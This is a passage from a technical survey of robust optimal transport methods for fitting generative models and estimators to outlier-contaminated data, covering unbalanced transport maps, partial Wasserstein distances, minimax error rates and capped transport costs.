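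Later generators have far lower FIDs, so these numbers are now of historical interest. The VisDA result is also indirect evidence about robust transport, because the experiment used an ordinary GAN loss instead of the Wasserstein one, to match its competitors, and added no outliers to the photographs. At the chosen radius of 0.2, the weights could discard up to 29% of the photographs, so the gain may come from postponing difficult ones as much as from ignoring bad ones.

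### UOTM: transport as the generator

*Generative Modeling through the Semi-dual Formulation of Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Choi, Choi and Kang, 2023) introduced another way to train with unbalanced transport. In its model, UOTM, mass moves from random noise to images, and the generator is the transport map. The transport cost is a small multiple of the squared distance between a noise vector and an image.

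The two-function dual becomes manageable because either function determines the best choice of the other. Given a function v on images, the best function on noise is the minimum over y of c(x, y) − v(y). Substituting this leaves a problem in v alone, called the semi-dual. The generator T finds the minimising image y for each noise vector x. With KL penalties, the network for v minimises

average over noise of e^(v(T(x)) − c(x, T(x))) + average over data of e^(−v(y))

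and the generator minimises the average of c(x, T(x)) − v(T(x)). The two networks take turns, as in a GAN. When v(y) rises at a real image, the second term falls at the rate e^(−v(y)), which at the optimum is also the fraction of that image's mass that the plan retains. The loss thus contains the weights already, and UOTM needs no third network to compute them.

The amount of reweighting is also limited. The exact transport plan is always available and has no divergence penalty, so the two divergences together cannot exceed its transport cost. Multiplying the cost by a smaller constant therefore forces a closer match to the data, including outliers.

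Researchers disagree about how easy the semi-dual is to optimise. Choi and colleagues cite a theorem that the relaxed objective controls errors in v itself, while the ordinary one controls only errors in the gradient of v. They credit this for stable training. *Fast and Large-Scale Unbalanced Optimal Transport via its Semi-Dual* (2026), which analyses a version with an entropy penalty, reports that gradient methods appear to suffer from poor conditioning, meaning that a step size suited to some directions is much too large or too small for others.

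To test robustness, Choi and colleagues added 1% MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 and compared UOTM with OTM, the same kind of model with exact marginal constraints. UOTM reached an FID of 4.56 and OTM 13.82. About half of this gap was already present on clean data, where the FIDs were 2.97 and 7.68. Contamination raised the FID by 1.6 for UOTM and 6.1 for OTM.

The FIDs were computed only on generated images that resembled CIFAR-10, so they measure the quality of the generated photographs and exclude the digits. Digits made up about 0.2% of UOTM's output, a fifth of their share in the data. This is consistent with a KL penalty, which downweights outliers but doesn't remove them entirely.

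A smaller test casts some doubt on the mechanism. The data came from N(1, 0.5²), with 1% outliers from N(−1, 0.5²). OTM generated samples that belonged to neither cluster, while UOTM concentrated on the main one. With a standard normal noise source, the paper's default, the penalty does not explain UOTM's result. Matching by rank sends the lowest 1% of the noise, everything below about −2.3, to the outliers. Without them, that noise would have to travel farther, to the lower edge of the main cluster, so an exact solution would give the outliers slightly more weight than their share. UOTM probably neglected them because of how the networks train. OTM's errors also come from training, because an exact map would reproduce both clusters and nothing in between.

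The method has since been applied to other tasks. *Experts-Guided Unbalanced Optimal Transport for ISP Learning from Unpaired and/or Paired Data* (Perevozchikov, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses the UOTM loss to train software that turns raw camera readings into finished photographs, so that over-exposed or blurred examples get less weight.

### Unbalanced maps for conditional generation

Many generators produce samples on request, such as an image of a given class. Outliers can do more harm here because each class has fewer samples. If a dataset has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, ten bad images with the same label make up 10% of that class.

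*Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps* (Yoon, Choi and Choi, 2026) extends UOTM to this case. Mass may move only between noise and data that share a label, and the distribution of labels must match exactly. Within each label, a divergence penalty replaces the marginal constraints. The relaxation can therefore discount odd images of cats, for example, but cannot reduce the overall share of cats. The potential and the generator also take the label as input, and training otherwise proceeds as in UOTM.

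Their robustness test uses points on two concentric circles, with one coordinate as the condition and the other as the value to generate. They placed 1% outliers in rings at various distances from the centre and measured W_2 between the generated points and the clean distribution.

| Distance of outliers from centre | Unbalanced map | Map with exact constraints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.047 | 0.205 | 4.4 |
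| 3 to 4 | 0.062 | 0.192 | 3.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.070 | 0.124 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.055 | 0.084 | 1.5 |

(The paper's table multiplies these values by a further 10⁻³. That is probably a misprint, as it would make the results with outliers about a thousand times better than those on clean data.)

The advantage shrinks as the outliers come closer, as the exponential law predicts. Yoon and colleagues report 0.045 for the unbalanced map and 0.063 for the exact map on clean circles, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio is barely higher with the nearest outliers, so most of the advantage there comes from easier training in general. Their image experiments used clean CIFAR-10, so they do not show how the method handles contaminated images.

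### Reweighting for simulation-based inference

To fit simulators that have no computable likelihood, Jacobs and colleagues use the semi-constrained distance that Le and colleagues had introduced for averaging several contaminated distributions:

loss(θ) = min over Q of ( W_2(Q, model with parameter θ)² + τ · KL(Q, data) )

Q is again the dataset with new weights. The dual in Jacobs and colleagues assigns a number g_j to each data point Y_j, and the best weights are proportional to e^(−g_j/τ). They use 1/τ as their parameter.

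The algorithm finds the numbers g_j by simulation. Each step draws one point X from the model and selects the data point Y_j with the smallest |X − Y_j|² − g_j. It lowers the selected point's g by the step size, then raises every g_j by the step size times the current weight of Y_j. The process settles when each data point is selected in a fraction of steps equal to its weight. An outlier at distance L from the model is not selected until its g is about L² higher than the others, and by then its weight has been multiplied by about e^(−L²/τ).

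In the running example, the ordinary squared W_2 at the correct θ = 0 is about 6.9. Removing the outliers adds a penalty of only τ · log(1/0.9), or about 0.04 at τ = 0.4, so the robust loss is no larger than that. Jacobs and colleagues prove a general bound for data in which a fraction ε are outliers and the remaining distribution has shifted slightly. For ε below 0.29, the loss at the correct parameter exceeds the minimum by at most τ(ε + ε²) plus the square of the shift. As with the GAN bound, other parameters may have an equally low loss.

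Lowering τ allows more reweighting but makes the loss less sensitive to errors in the model, even when the data are clean. Suppose the data follow N(0, 1) and the model is N(θ, 1). The ordinary squared Wasserstein distance is θ². Reweighting can move the data's mean part of the way towards θ, which reduces the loss to θ² · τ/(τ + 2). At τ = 0.4, the loss is only a sixth as sensitive to θ. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes the average squared distance from a simulated point to the nearest data point, and a model with adjustable spread can then collapse onto a single observation.

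To choose τ, Jacobs and colleagues try 15 values between 0.01 and 100 and plot the W_2 distance between each fitted model and its reweighted data. As τ decreases, the distance falls steeply while the outliers lose weight, then levels off. The bend in the curve marks a suitable value. For a normal model and 1,000 observations, with 5% of them at 10, the bend came at τ = 0.4. By the weighted-average rule, ordinary W_2 would place the mean near 0.5 instead of 0.

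Jacobs and colleagues ran a harder test on the g-and-k distribution, whose four parameters control location, scale, skewness and tail weight. In the data, 5% of values were outliers at 50, and the rest were rounded down to multiples of 0.05. They fitted 20 datasets of 1,000 observations and 20 of 5,000, resampling each dataset 100 times to measure uncertainty. Estimates of all four parameters stayed accurate for τ between 0.29 and 2. A rival method based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares distributions through a smoothing kernel, estimated skewness very inaccurately when the kernel was made slightly wider.

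With 5,000 observations, the robust method's 95% confidence intervals covered the true values at high rates for every parameter except the tail parameter. Coverage for that parameter was lower but improved with sample size. At these settings the procedure needs billions of simulator runs, which is practical for a formula such as g-and-k but not for a slow scientific simulation.

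## Leaving a fixed fraction of the data unmatched: partial transport

Reweighting methods control how much data they discard only indirectly, through a penalty τ or a radius ρ. Partial transport sets the amount directly. If at most a fraction ε of the data is bad, the plan may leave a fraction ε of the mass unmatched without penalty, however far away it lies, but must match the rest.

### Transport plans with mass left over

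In a partial plan, each row sums to at most the mass of P at that position, each column sums to at most the mass of Q at that position, and the whole table sums to 1 − ε. The partial Wasserstein distance, or partial W_p, is the p-th root of the lowest transport cost among such plans.

In the earlier example with places at 0, 1 and 3, W_1 is 0.9 because P has 0.3 too much mass at 0 and Q has 0.3 too much at 3. With ε = 0.1, the best partial plan leaves out 0.1 at position 0 in P and 0.1 at position 3 in Q. The remaining excess of 0.2 moves a distance of 3, which gives a value of 0.6. In general the value is 0.9 − 3ε until ε reaches 0.3, where it becomes zero.

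Partial transport was studied before it was used against outliers. Luis Caffarelli and Robert McCann studied it in a 2010 mathematical paper, and Alessio Figalli studied it for squared distances the same year. Nietert and colleagues credit Caffarelli and McCann with a trick that turns partial transport into ordinary transport by adding a dummy point with mass ε to each side. Moving mass between a real point and a dummy has zero cost, and moving it from one dummy to the other has infinite cost. The dummy in Q therefore receives exactly ε of P's mass, and the dummy in P supplies exactly ε of Q's. Any solver for ordinary transport, including Sinkhorn's algorithm, can handle the extended problem once a large finite number replaces the infinite cost.

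Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld turned partial transport into a method for robust estimation in a 2022 conference paper and a longer 2024 version. They prove that if each side has n equally weighted samples and εn is a whole number, some optimal plan keeps (1 − ε)n samples on each side at full weight and drops the others. Partial transport can therefore keep or drop a doubtful sample whole, whereas the reweighting methods could give it half its weight.

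### Removing, adding and replacing mass

Suppose the best plan leaves out a piece α of P and a piece β of Q, each with mass ε. Now put β back into Q and also add a copy of β to what remains of P. The two copies lie in the same place and match each other at distance zero, so the cost does not rise. The plan now moves P − α + β onto the whole of Q. Since P − α + β differs from P by the replacement of a mass ε, it lies within total variation distance ε of P. Nietert and colleagues prove that the two problems have exactly the same value:

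partial W_p(P, Q) = min over P′ of W_p(P′, Q), subject to total variation distance(P′, P) ≤ ε

Putting α back as well gives another form of the problem, in which we add β to P and α to Q and transport one enlarged distribution to the other, without removing any mass. Removing mass from one side has the same effect as adding it to the other, and this symmetry later leads to a simple dual.

The form with P′ shows why the partial distance suits contaminated data. Both models of contamination keep the clean distribution within total variation distance ε of the contaminated one, so P′ can be the clean distribution. The partial distance between the two is then zero, wherever the outliers lie. This holds even if an adversary deletes good samples, because P′ may add mass as well as remove it. If the adversary has deleted all 40 images of a rare category, the distance penalizes neither a model that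 still generates the category nor one that doesn't, so minimizing the distance cannot restore the category.

The partial distance is not a metric, because it is zero whenever two distributions lie within total variation distance ε of each other. It still satisfies a triangle inequality in which the budgets add. The distance from P to R with budget ε₁ + ε₂ is at most the distance from P to Q with budget ε₁ plus the distance from Q to R with budget ε₂.

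In the running example, with 10% outliers and the model N(θ, 1), the partial W_1 distance depends on the budget as follows:

| Budget ε | Partial W_1 at θ = 0, outliers at 10 | Partial W_1 at θ = 0, outliers at 100 | Values of θ with zero distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 4.96 | none |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | only 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 to 0.24 |

With a budget of 0.05, half of the outliers must still be matched, and the distance grows without limit as they move away. With the correct budget, the distance is zero only at the correct θ. A budget of 0.15 also allows the plan to leave some clean data unmatched, so the distance no longer differs between small shifts of the model. The χ² ball of Balaji and colleagues behaved similarly when its radius was too small or too large.

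### Why the critic goes flat over outliers

For p = 1, the partial distance has a dual with a single function. To derive it, start from the form that adds mass. The task is to choose α and β, each with mass ε, so that moving P + β onto Q + α costs as little as possible. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, that cost is the maximum, over functions φ with slope at most 1, of

(average of φ under P) + (total of φ over β) − (average of φ under Q) − (total of φ over α)

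For a fixed φ, the expression is smallest when β lies where φ is lowest and α lies where φ is highest. The added mass then contributes ε · min φ − ε · max φ. If the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter, the result is

partial W_1(P, Q) = max over φ of ( average of φ under P − average of φ under Q − ε · (max φ − min φ) )

Adding a constant to φ changes nothing here, so we can centre φ to make its highest value equal to minus its lowest. Its range is then twice its largest absolute value, ‖φ‖∞, and the penalty becomes 2ε‖φ‖∞. Swapping the minimum and the maximum needs more care. The 2022 paper justifies the swap for bounded spaces with a minimax theorem, and the 2024 version covers unbounded spaces by applying ordinary duality to the problem with dummy points.

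In the three-place example, φ(x) = −x has a gap of 0.9 and a range of 3, so its value is 0.9 − 3ε. This equals the cost of the partial plan found earlier, so φ and the plan are both optimal.

The derivation depends on adding mass instead of removing it. Mass can be added anywhere, so the best place to add it depends only on φ. Removal is limited to places that already have mass, and a direct search over the total variation ball would have to respect that limit for every φ. Caffarelli and McCann's own dual needs two functions even at p = 1, and Balaji and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they trained two critics.

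Cutting a small height h off the top of φ lowers the penalty by εh. It also lowers the gap between the averages by about h times the surplus of data over model in the region that was cut. If that surplus is smaller than ε, the cut raises the objective. The best critic therefore rises above a given level only if the data in the region above that level outweigh the model by at least ε. An isolated group of outliers with a share below ε is too small to meet this condition, so the critic levels off before it reaches them.

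In the running example with θ = 0, a budget of 0.05 is too small to leave all the outliers unmatched, since they make up 10% of the data. The best critic is flat below 0 and rises with slope 1 from 0 to 10. Its gap of 0.96 minus its penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 gives the 0.46 in the table. With a budget of 0.10, no critic does better than a constant function, so the distance is zero.

Nietert and colleagues prove that the data the best plan omits always lie where the critic is at its maximum, and that the omitted model mass lies where the critic is at its minimum. They also show that the dual amounts to trimming when the samples are equally weighted. For each candidate critic, one drops the εn real samples with the highest scores and the matching share of the model's samples, then averages over the rest.

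Since the generator moves its samples up the critic's slope, a flat critic gives it no reason to move them towards the outliers.

### A one-line change to the Wasserstein GAN

A generator's samples contain no outliers, so in training only the data need a budget. Nietert and colleagues use a one-sided distance that deletes a fraction ε of the data, rescales the rest to total mass 1 and compares it with the whole model:

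one-sided W_1(data, model) = min over P′ of W_1(P′, model), subject to P′ ≤ data/(1 − ε)

To find the dual, we multiply everything by 1 − ε. The problem is then to remove a piece α of mass ε from the data and move the rest onto (1 − ε) · model. Adding α to both sides turns this into transport from the full dataset to (1 − ε) · model + α, which is Huber's mixture with the model in place of the clean distribution. The one-sided distance therefore measures how well the model could fit the data if a fraction ε of the data came from an arbitrary second source.

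For a fixed critic f, the second source reduces the gap most if it sits where f is highest. This gives

(1 − ε) · one-sided W_1 = max over f of ( average of f over data − (1 − ε) · average of f over generated samples − ε · max f )

The last term must have a minus sign. Adding a constant c to f changes the three terms by c, −(1 − ε)c and −εc, which cancel. With a plus sign, the changes would add up to 2εc, so raising all the critic's scores equally would increase the objective without limit. The 2024 version has a plus in this formula and in the training objective below it. The formula and the line of code in the 2022 version have the minus.

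In training, the highest score in the current batch of real samples approximates max f, so only one line of an existing Wasserstein GAN has to change. With 64 real images per batch and ε = 0.25, the highest-scoring image gets a weight of 1/64 − 0.25, or about −0.23, while each of the others keeps a weight of 1/64. Each critic step therefore strongly pushes down the score of the highest-scoring real image. If a group of outliers scores highest, different members of the group are pushed down at different steps until their scores are no longer exceptional. Unlike the method of Balaji and colleagues, this one needs no weight network.

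The 2022 paper also shows that the duality still holds with many of the regularisers that practitioners add to the critic's loss. This matters because most implementations penalise steep gradients instead of strictly limiting the critic's slope. However, taking the maximum over a batch makes the objective non-smooth, and Nietert and colleagues give no guarantee that training finds the optimum. The distance itself also doesn't prevent a flexible generator from copying the outliers. The next section returns to this objection.

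### Noise among digits and digits among faces

Nietert and colleagues tested the change on two contaminated image datasets. They made no other adjustments to the standard code.

| | Handwritten digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, 80% | MNIST | CelebA-HQ |
| Outliers, 20% | uniform random noise | MNIST digits |
| Model | Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | StyleGAN 2 |
| Budget ε | 0.25 | 0.25 |
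| Training | 125,000 batches of 64 | 100,000 batches of 32 |
| Time on one V100 graphics card | 5 hours | 20 hours |

In both cases the ordinary model reproduced the contamination, while the modified one mostly did not. Nietert and colleagues describe the face model as largely free of outliers. They fixed the number of batches in advance and displayed the generated images without hand-picking the best.

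The face experiment is more informative because it uses StyleGAN 2, a leading image generator in 2020 that adds several regularisers of its own. The change evidently works outside the simple setting of the theory, but the evidence is visual. Neither experiment includes a score or a count of the remaining outliers. Only a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, which a later section covers, includes FIDs.

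The budget was also larger than the contamination. At ε = 0.25 with 20% outliers, a further 5% of the dataset, or about 6% of the clean images, can go unmatched. A model could therefore leave out unusual faces, and a page of sample images would not reveal the omission. The tests also used outliers that are easy to separate, since noise and digits look nothing like the clean images.

### Resilience and the smallest possible error

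If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the data, the error in estimating the clean distribution can be arbitrarily large unless we make assumptions about that distribution. For example, a clean distribution may have 1% of its mass at distance 1,000 from the rest, and no method can distinguish this mass from contamination. Nietert and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called resilience. A distribution is resilient with radius r at level ε if deleting any fraction ε of its mass, and rescaling the rest, moves it by at most r in W_p. The distribution in the example has a radius of at least 10 under W_1 at level ε = 0.01, since deleting the distant 1% moves it by 0.01 × 1,000.

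Resilience gives a bound on the error. Suppose every distribution in the model family, including the clean one, is resilient with radius r at level 2ε. With unlimited data, minimising the partial distance selects a member of the family within total variation distance ε of the contaminated distribution. The clean distribution is also that close, so the selected and clean distributions differ by at most 2ε and share at least 1 − 2ε of their mass. Deleting at most 2ε of the mass from either one leaves the shared part. By resilience, each lies within r of the rescaled shared part, so by the triangle inequality they lie within 2r of each other.

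The argument works for any ε below one half and doesn't use the position of the outliers. But it requires that the family exclude the contaminated distribution when the outliers are far away. The family of normal distributions in the running example excludes it, but the family defined by a large neural network may not.

The radius r depends on what one assumes about the clean data. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a family of clean distributions. To bound it from below, suppose a share 1 − ε of the data lies at 0 and a share ε lies at distance L. This could be the clean distribution with no corruption, or all the clean data could lie at 0 and the rest could be outliers. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, even with infinitely many samples. The two candidate clean distributions are ε^(1/p) · L apart, so every estimate is at least half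 that far from one of them.

The assumptions determine how large L can be. If the clean variance is at most σ², then εL² can be at most about σ², which allows L = σ/√ε. Under W_1 the two candidates are then ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε apart. In d dimensions with variance at most σ² in every direction, the rare mass can spread out in all directions at once. Its typical distance from 0 is then σ√(d/ε), and the separation becomes

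ε · σ√(d/ε) = σ√(dε)

Nietert and colleagues prove that minimising the partial distance achieves this rate, up to a constant factor, for ε up to 0.49. No other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. They also analyse sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

| Assumption about the clean data | Minimax error in W_1 | Minimax error in W_2 |
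|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√(dε) | σ√d |
| Sub-Gaussian with scale σ | σε√(d + log(1/ε)) | σ√(ε(d + log(1/ε))) |

(The entries leave out constant factors.)

A typical clean sample lies about σ√d from the mean. Under bounded variance, the W_1 error is about √ε times this spread, or 22% of it at 5% contamination and 10% at 1%. With light tails, the error falls to about ε times the spread. The entry for W_2 under bounded variance does not contain ε, so even slight contamination can cause an error as large as the spread. This is because W_2 squares distances, which gives a large effect to a rare and remote part of the clean distribution that no method can verify.

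Finite sampling adds a further error, even without contamination. For W_1 with n samples in d > 2 dimensions, this error is of the order of σ · n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.50 for a thousand samples and 0.25 for a million. In a hundred dimensions, it is still 0.87 for a million. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for images, as Nietert and colleagues acknowledge, unless the data's intrinsic dimension is much lower than the number of pixels. If the clean data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, k replaces d in both parts of the error.

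The partial distance handles finite samples well because it can separate contamination error from sampling error. The contaminated and clean samples differ in at most εn points, so the budget for unmatched data covers that difference completely. This leaves only the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the clean samples and the distribution that produced them, so a few very distant outliers do not slow convergence. A small optimisation error also does little harm, because a fit that misses the minimum by δ adds at most a multiple of δ to the bound.

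Total variation distance gives the same rates with unlimited data, so these guarantees alone don't make partial transport the only sensible choice. Nietert and colleagues show that total variation also nearly matches these rates with finite samples if the family is wide enough to include discrete distributions. The estimate would then be a cleaned-up dataset instead of a smooth model. The practical advantage of partial transport is that a critic network can approximate its dual.

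### Estimating the distance between two contaminated datasets

When the goal is the distance itself, for example to test whether two datasets come from the same source, one can estimate the clean W_p by computing the partial distance between the two contaminated datasets. This works only if the contamination fraction ε is below one third, whereas model fitting works for ε up to one half.

Suppose all of P lies at 0 and all of Q lies at L, so the true W_1 is L. An adversary who controls a third of each dataset can move a third of P to L and a third of Q to 0. The corrupted P then has two thirds of its mass at 0, and the corrupted Q has one third there. They differ by only a third, which partial transport can leave unmatched, so the estimate is zero. In general, corrupting each dataset reduces the difference between them by ε, and the estimator leaves out another ε, so the estimate falls to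 zero once 3ε reaches 1. Nietert and colleagues prove that an adversary can do the same to any pair of distributions. The fraction of corrupted data at which an estimator fails completely is called its breakdown point.

Even when ε is below one third, the estimate can be much too low. In the same example with ε = 0.1, it is 0.7L. For p = 1, the general error bound is 3ε times the true distance, plus twice the resilience radius at level 3ε, plus sampling error. The first term shrinks with the true distance, which suits a test of equality. For ε up to one quarter, Nietert and colleagues show that a threshold of 3r eventually accepts equal distributions and rejects any pair more than 45r apart, a wide gap that reflects a cautious guarantee.

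Under stronger conditions, the rescaled partial distance with the correct budget equals the clean W_p exactly. The 2022 paper considers Huber contamination in which the outliers lie farther from the clean data, and from the other dataset's outliers, than any two clean points lie from each other. Removing an outlier then always reduces the distance more than removing a clean point. Under the same conditions, the paper also gives a way to find an unknown ε, which a later section covers with the other tuning methods.

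### Predictors that face both outliers and a changed environment

Partial transport is also used to train predictors for conditions that differ from the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within some distance ρ of the training data. This is often a Wasserstein distance, because gradual changes, such as a new camera or a slightly different population, move many samples a little. But if the training data contain outliers, the method protects the predictor against changes from the wrong starting distribution.

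In 2023, Nietert, Goldfeld and Soroosh Shafiee proposed replacing the Wasserstein distance in this scheme with the partial one. Their motivation comes from the budgeted triangle inequality. If the training data differ from the clean distribution in a fraction ε of the mass, and the test distribution lies within W_p distance ρ of the clean one, the partial distance between the training data and the test distribution is at most ρ. The worst case is therefore taken over a set that includes the test distribution.

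In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that this scheme is the wrong way to handle bad training data, and they raise three objections to it. In their view, it fits problems where the training data are clean and the outliers appear at test time.

Their main example is robust mean estimation, the most basic task in robust statistics. The predictor is a single point w, and the loss is its squared distance to a sample. For any p below 2, the worst-case loss is infinite for every w, so the method cannot choose between candidates. At p = 1, for example, moving a mass ρ/R over a distance R uses the whole allowance ρ but adds about ρR to the average squared loss, and this increase grows without bound as R grows. Other methods estimate the mean under the same combination of outliers and small shifts with an error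 of order σ√ε + ρ.

This example shows a problem with combining W_1 with a squared loss more than a problem with partial transport. The calculation doesn't involve the budget ε, and it shows that ordinary Wasserstein optimisation fails in the same way on clean data. Li and colleagues point out that W_1 gives an infinite worst case for any loss that grows faster than linearly, and they restrict their own method to losses that grow at most linearly.

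The budget causes a further problem in the scheme as written, because the partial distance also leaves a fraction ε of the test distribution unmatched. In the worst case, that fraction can be infinitely far away, whatever p is. A bound on the variance of the candidate distributions, like the one in the minimax theory, would prevent both kinds of infinite loss.

The objection about the limit of small shifts is harder to answer. Li and colleagues prove that as ρ goes to zero, the scheme becomes a variant of conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over the worst cases. It should become an ordinary robust estimator, since only the outliers remain to be dealt with. Instead, the worst-case distribution keeps the fraction 1 − ε of the training data with the highest losses and discards the samples that fit best. It therefore tends to keep the outliers, which usually have high losses.

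In the running example with outliers at 10 and ε = 0.1, this rule puts the estimated mean at about 1.0, the same as the plain average of the contaminated data. Minimising the partial distance gives 0. The budget is the same, but a worst-case method uses it to find the least favourable explanation of the data, rather than the most favourable one as a fit does. A variance bound would again help against very distant outliers, since a fraction ε of the data at distance L adds about εL² to the variance, but outliers within about σ/√ε could remain.

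The remaining objection is that the guarantees for the 2023 scheme get worse as the dimension of the data, or of the features that matter for the loss, increases. The factor √d in the minimax rate is unavoidable when estimating the whole distribution, but a linear predictor depends on the data only through one direction. Nietert and colleagues found a similar effect in their 2024 paper. When they measured the error only on the worst k-dimensional projection of the data, k replaced d in the rate.

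Li and colleagues propose treating W_1 shifts and corrupted data separately. For linear predictors with a convex loss of bounded slope, protecting against W_1 shifts means adding a multiple of the size of the weight vector to the average loss. Their algorithm then minimises this sum on the corrupted data in small steps, each using a robust estimate of the mean instead of an ordinary average over the samples. The resulting loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most a constant times the product of σ√ε, the loss's maximum slope and the length of the best weight vector. The dimension d affects only the number of samples required, which grows roughly as d/ε. The guarantee covers linear regression with absolute errors, logistic regression and support vector machines, but not neural networks.

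## Capping the cost of moving any sample

Reweighting and partial transport protect a fit by relaxing the marginal constraints. Mukherjee and colleagues keep the constraints and change the price of transport. Their method, ROBOT (for robust optimal transport), still moves every sample in full, but no journey costs more than a fixed ceiling:

capped cost(P, Q) = min over T of Σ T(x, y) · min( c(x, y), 2λ )

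The parameter λ sets the maximum cost, which is 2λ. Any solver for ordinary transport, including Sinkhorn's algorithm, can handle this problem once all costs above 2λ are reduced to 2λ. Ofir Pele and Michael Werman truncated transport costs in 2009, mainly to save computing time, and mentioned that this might also help against outliers.

In the running example, 10% of the data sit at 10 and the model is N(θ, 1). If cost is distance and λ = 1, the ceiling is 2, so the outliers add at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the cost, whether they lie at 10 or at 1,000. The capped cost is lowest at the correct θ = 0, where it is 0.20, and rises to 0.28 at θ = ±0.25 and 0.43 at θ = ±0.5. Ordinary W_1 gave θ = 0.14 because it had to match the outliers to the top tenth of the model. With the cap, the cost of moving an outlier is 2 wherever in the model it goes, so the plan can spread the outliers evenly over the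 model and leave the clean samples where they are.

A sample beyond the ceiling also has no influence on θ, because bringing the model slightly closer to it does not lower the transport cost. Under W_1, it would have as much influence as any other sample.

### Why a ceiling is a penalty on altered mass

Mukherjee and colleagues began with a different problem, in which one may alter the data at a price:

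min over P′ of ( transport cost(P′, Q) + λ · ‖P′ − P‖₁ )

Here P′ has total mass 1, and ‖P′ − P‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in mass. Taking mass m away from one place and putting it in another changes this sum by 2m, so it costs 2λm. (The paper defines total variation with a factor of one half for continuous distributions and without it for datasets. The ceiling of 2λ goes with the version without the half.)

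The two problems have the same value. Wherever the best capped plan moves a mass m from x to y at a true cost above 2λ per unit, we can instead delete that mass at x and create it at y, so that it doesn't need to move. The penalty for this change is 2λm, which equals the capped cost of moving the mass. The minimum cost when altering the data is therefore no higher than the minimum capped cost.

Conversely, start with the best altered dataset P′. The original mass that remains in P′ travels at its true cost, which is at least the capped cost. The deleted mass can go to the points of Q that received the newly created mass, at a capped cost of at most 2λ per unit, which the penalty already covers. The total cost with capping is therefore no higher than the total cost of altering the data. Mukherjee and colleagues prove the result for finite datasets with any cost that is zero for staying put,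 and for continuous distributions when the cost is a distance.

The first half of the argument also shows how to find the discarded samples. One solves the capped problem, marks every entry of the plan whose true cost exceeds 2λ, and adds up the marked mass in each row. A sample that loses all its mass this way is an outlier. In the earlier example with places at 0, 1 and 3, the plan for λ = 1 sends 0.3 from 0 to 3 at the capped cost of 2. The true cost is 3, so the place at 0 loses 0.3 of its 0.5 mass. With λ = 2, it loses no mass.

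Raising the ceiling never increases the total mass discarded. For any fixed alteration of the data, the cost is a straight line in λ whose slope is the amount altered, and the minimum over these lines gets flatter as λ grows. The paper's main text states the opposite, that a larger λ flags more samples. The appendix has the direction right, stating that a sample flagged at a large λ is also flagged at any smaller one, but the proof omits one case.

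### The objection to a fixed allowance

Partial transport lets P′ differ from the data by a fixed amount without penalty. Mukherjee and colleagues considered and rejected this because the distance is then zero for every model within total variation distance ε of the data. Suppose the data are clean and follow N(0, 1), with ε = 0.1. The two-sided partial distance is zero for every N(θ, 1) with |θ| ≤ 0.25, so minimising it cannot find the right θ, even with unlimited data. The capped cost at λ = 1 is about 0.68·|θ| for small θ and is zero only at the correct value, θ = 0.

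A penalty and a limit are usually interchangeable in optimisation, since for any one pair of distributions some penalty λ discards exactly the share ε. But that λ depends on the pair, and fitting compares the data with many models, so a fixed λ discards a different amount for each of them.

Nietert and colleagues can reply with their lower bound on the error. When two candidate models lie within ε of each other, contamination can hide the difference from every method. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives the corresponding limit for Huber's mixture as a total variation distance of ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 0.11, the distance between N(0, 1) and N(0.28, 1). Adding 10% contamination to each where the other has the higher density produces the same mixture from both, so the capped cost cannot recover the true distribution either.

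The reply concerns the worst case, and much real contamination is milder. The two-sided distance loses precision if the data are cleaner than the budget assumes. It also loses precision when the outliers are distant and the budget is too large, as with the budget of 0.15 in the running example. The capped cost selects θ = 0 there without needing the share of outliers. It does need a suitable distance scale, with the cap set above the distance most clean samples move and below the distance to the outliers.

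The objection applies only partly to the one-sided distance that Nietert and colleagues use for their GANs. Removing a tenth of N(0, 1) cannot produce N(0.25, 1), because the shifted curve is too high in one tail, so the one-sided distance between them is about 0.10. But a generator that omits a category making up 5% of clean data still has a distance of zero at ε = 0.1. Under the capped cost, the omission adds 0.05 × 2λ to the distance if the category is far enough from all other data to reach the cap.

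### A critic with a limited range

To train a GAN with the capped cost, one needs a dual form. Nietert and colleagues state that the dual of Mukherjee and colleagues' problem involves two functions even at p = 1. Ma and colleagues show that one is enough when the cost is a distance. The capped distance min(d, 2λ) is itself a metric, so the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem applies to it directly:

capped W_1(P, Q) = max over f of ( average of f under P − average of f under Q )

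where f has slope at most 1 and its highest and lowest values differ by at most 2λ. A critic whose last layer has a bounded output can satisfy the extra condition.

Partial transport limits the mass and penalises the critic's range, while the capped cost penalises the mass and limits the critic's range. Comparing the two duals gives an exact relation:

partial W_1 with budget ε = max over λ of ( capped W_1 with ceiling 2λ − 2λε )

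In the three-place example, the capped distance is 0.3 × 2λ until the ceiling reaches 3. The maximum is therefore at 2λ = 3 and equals 0.9 − 3ε, as before.

Ma and colleagues prove that capped W_1 is a metric on distributions, so it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This solves the identification problem for the rigid model N(θ, 1), but it is a drawback for a flexible generator. In the running example, a generator that copies the contaminated data, outliers included, has a capped distance of zero, while one that produces only N(0, 1) has a distance of 0.2. The partial distance was the same for both generators, but minimizing the capped distance favors the contaminated copy.

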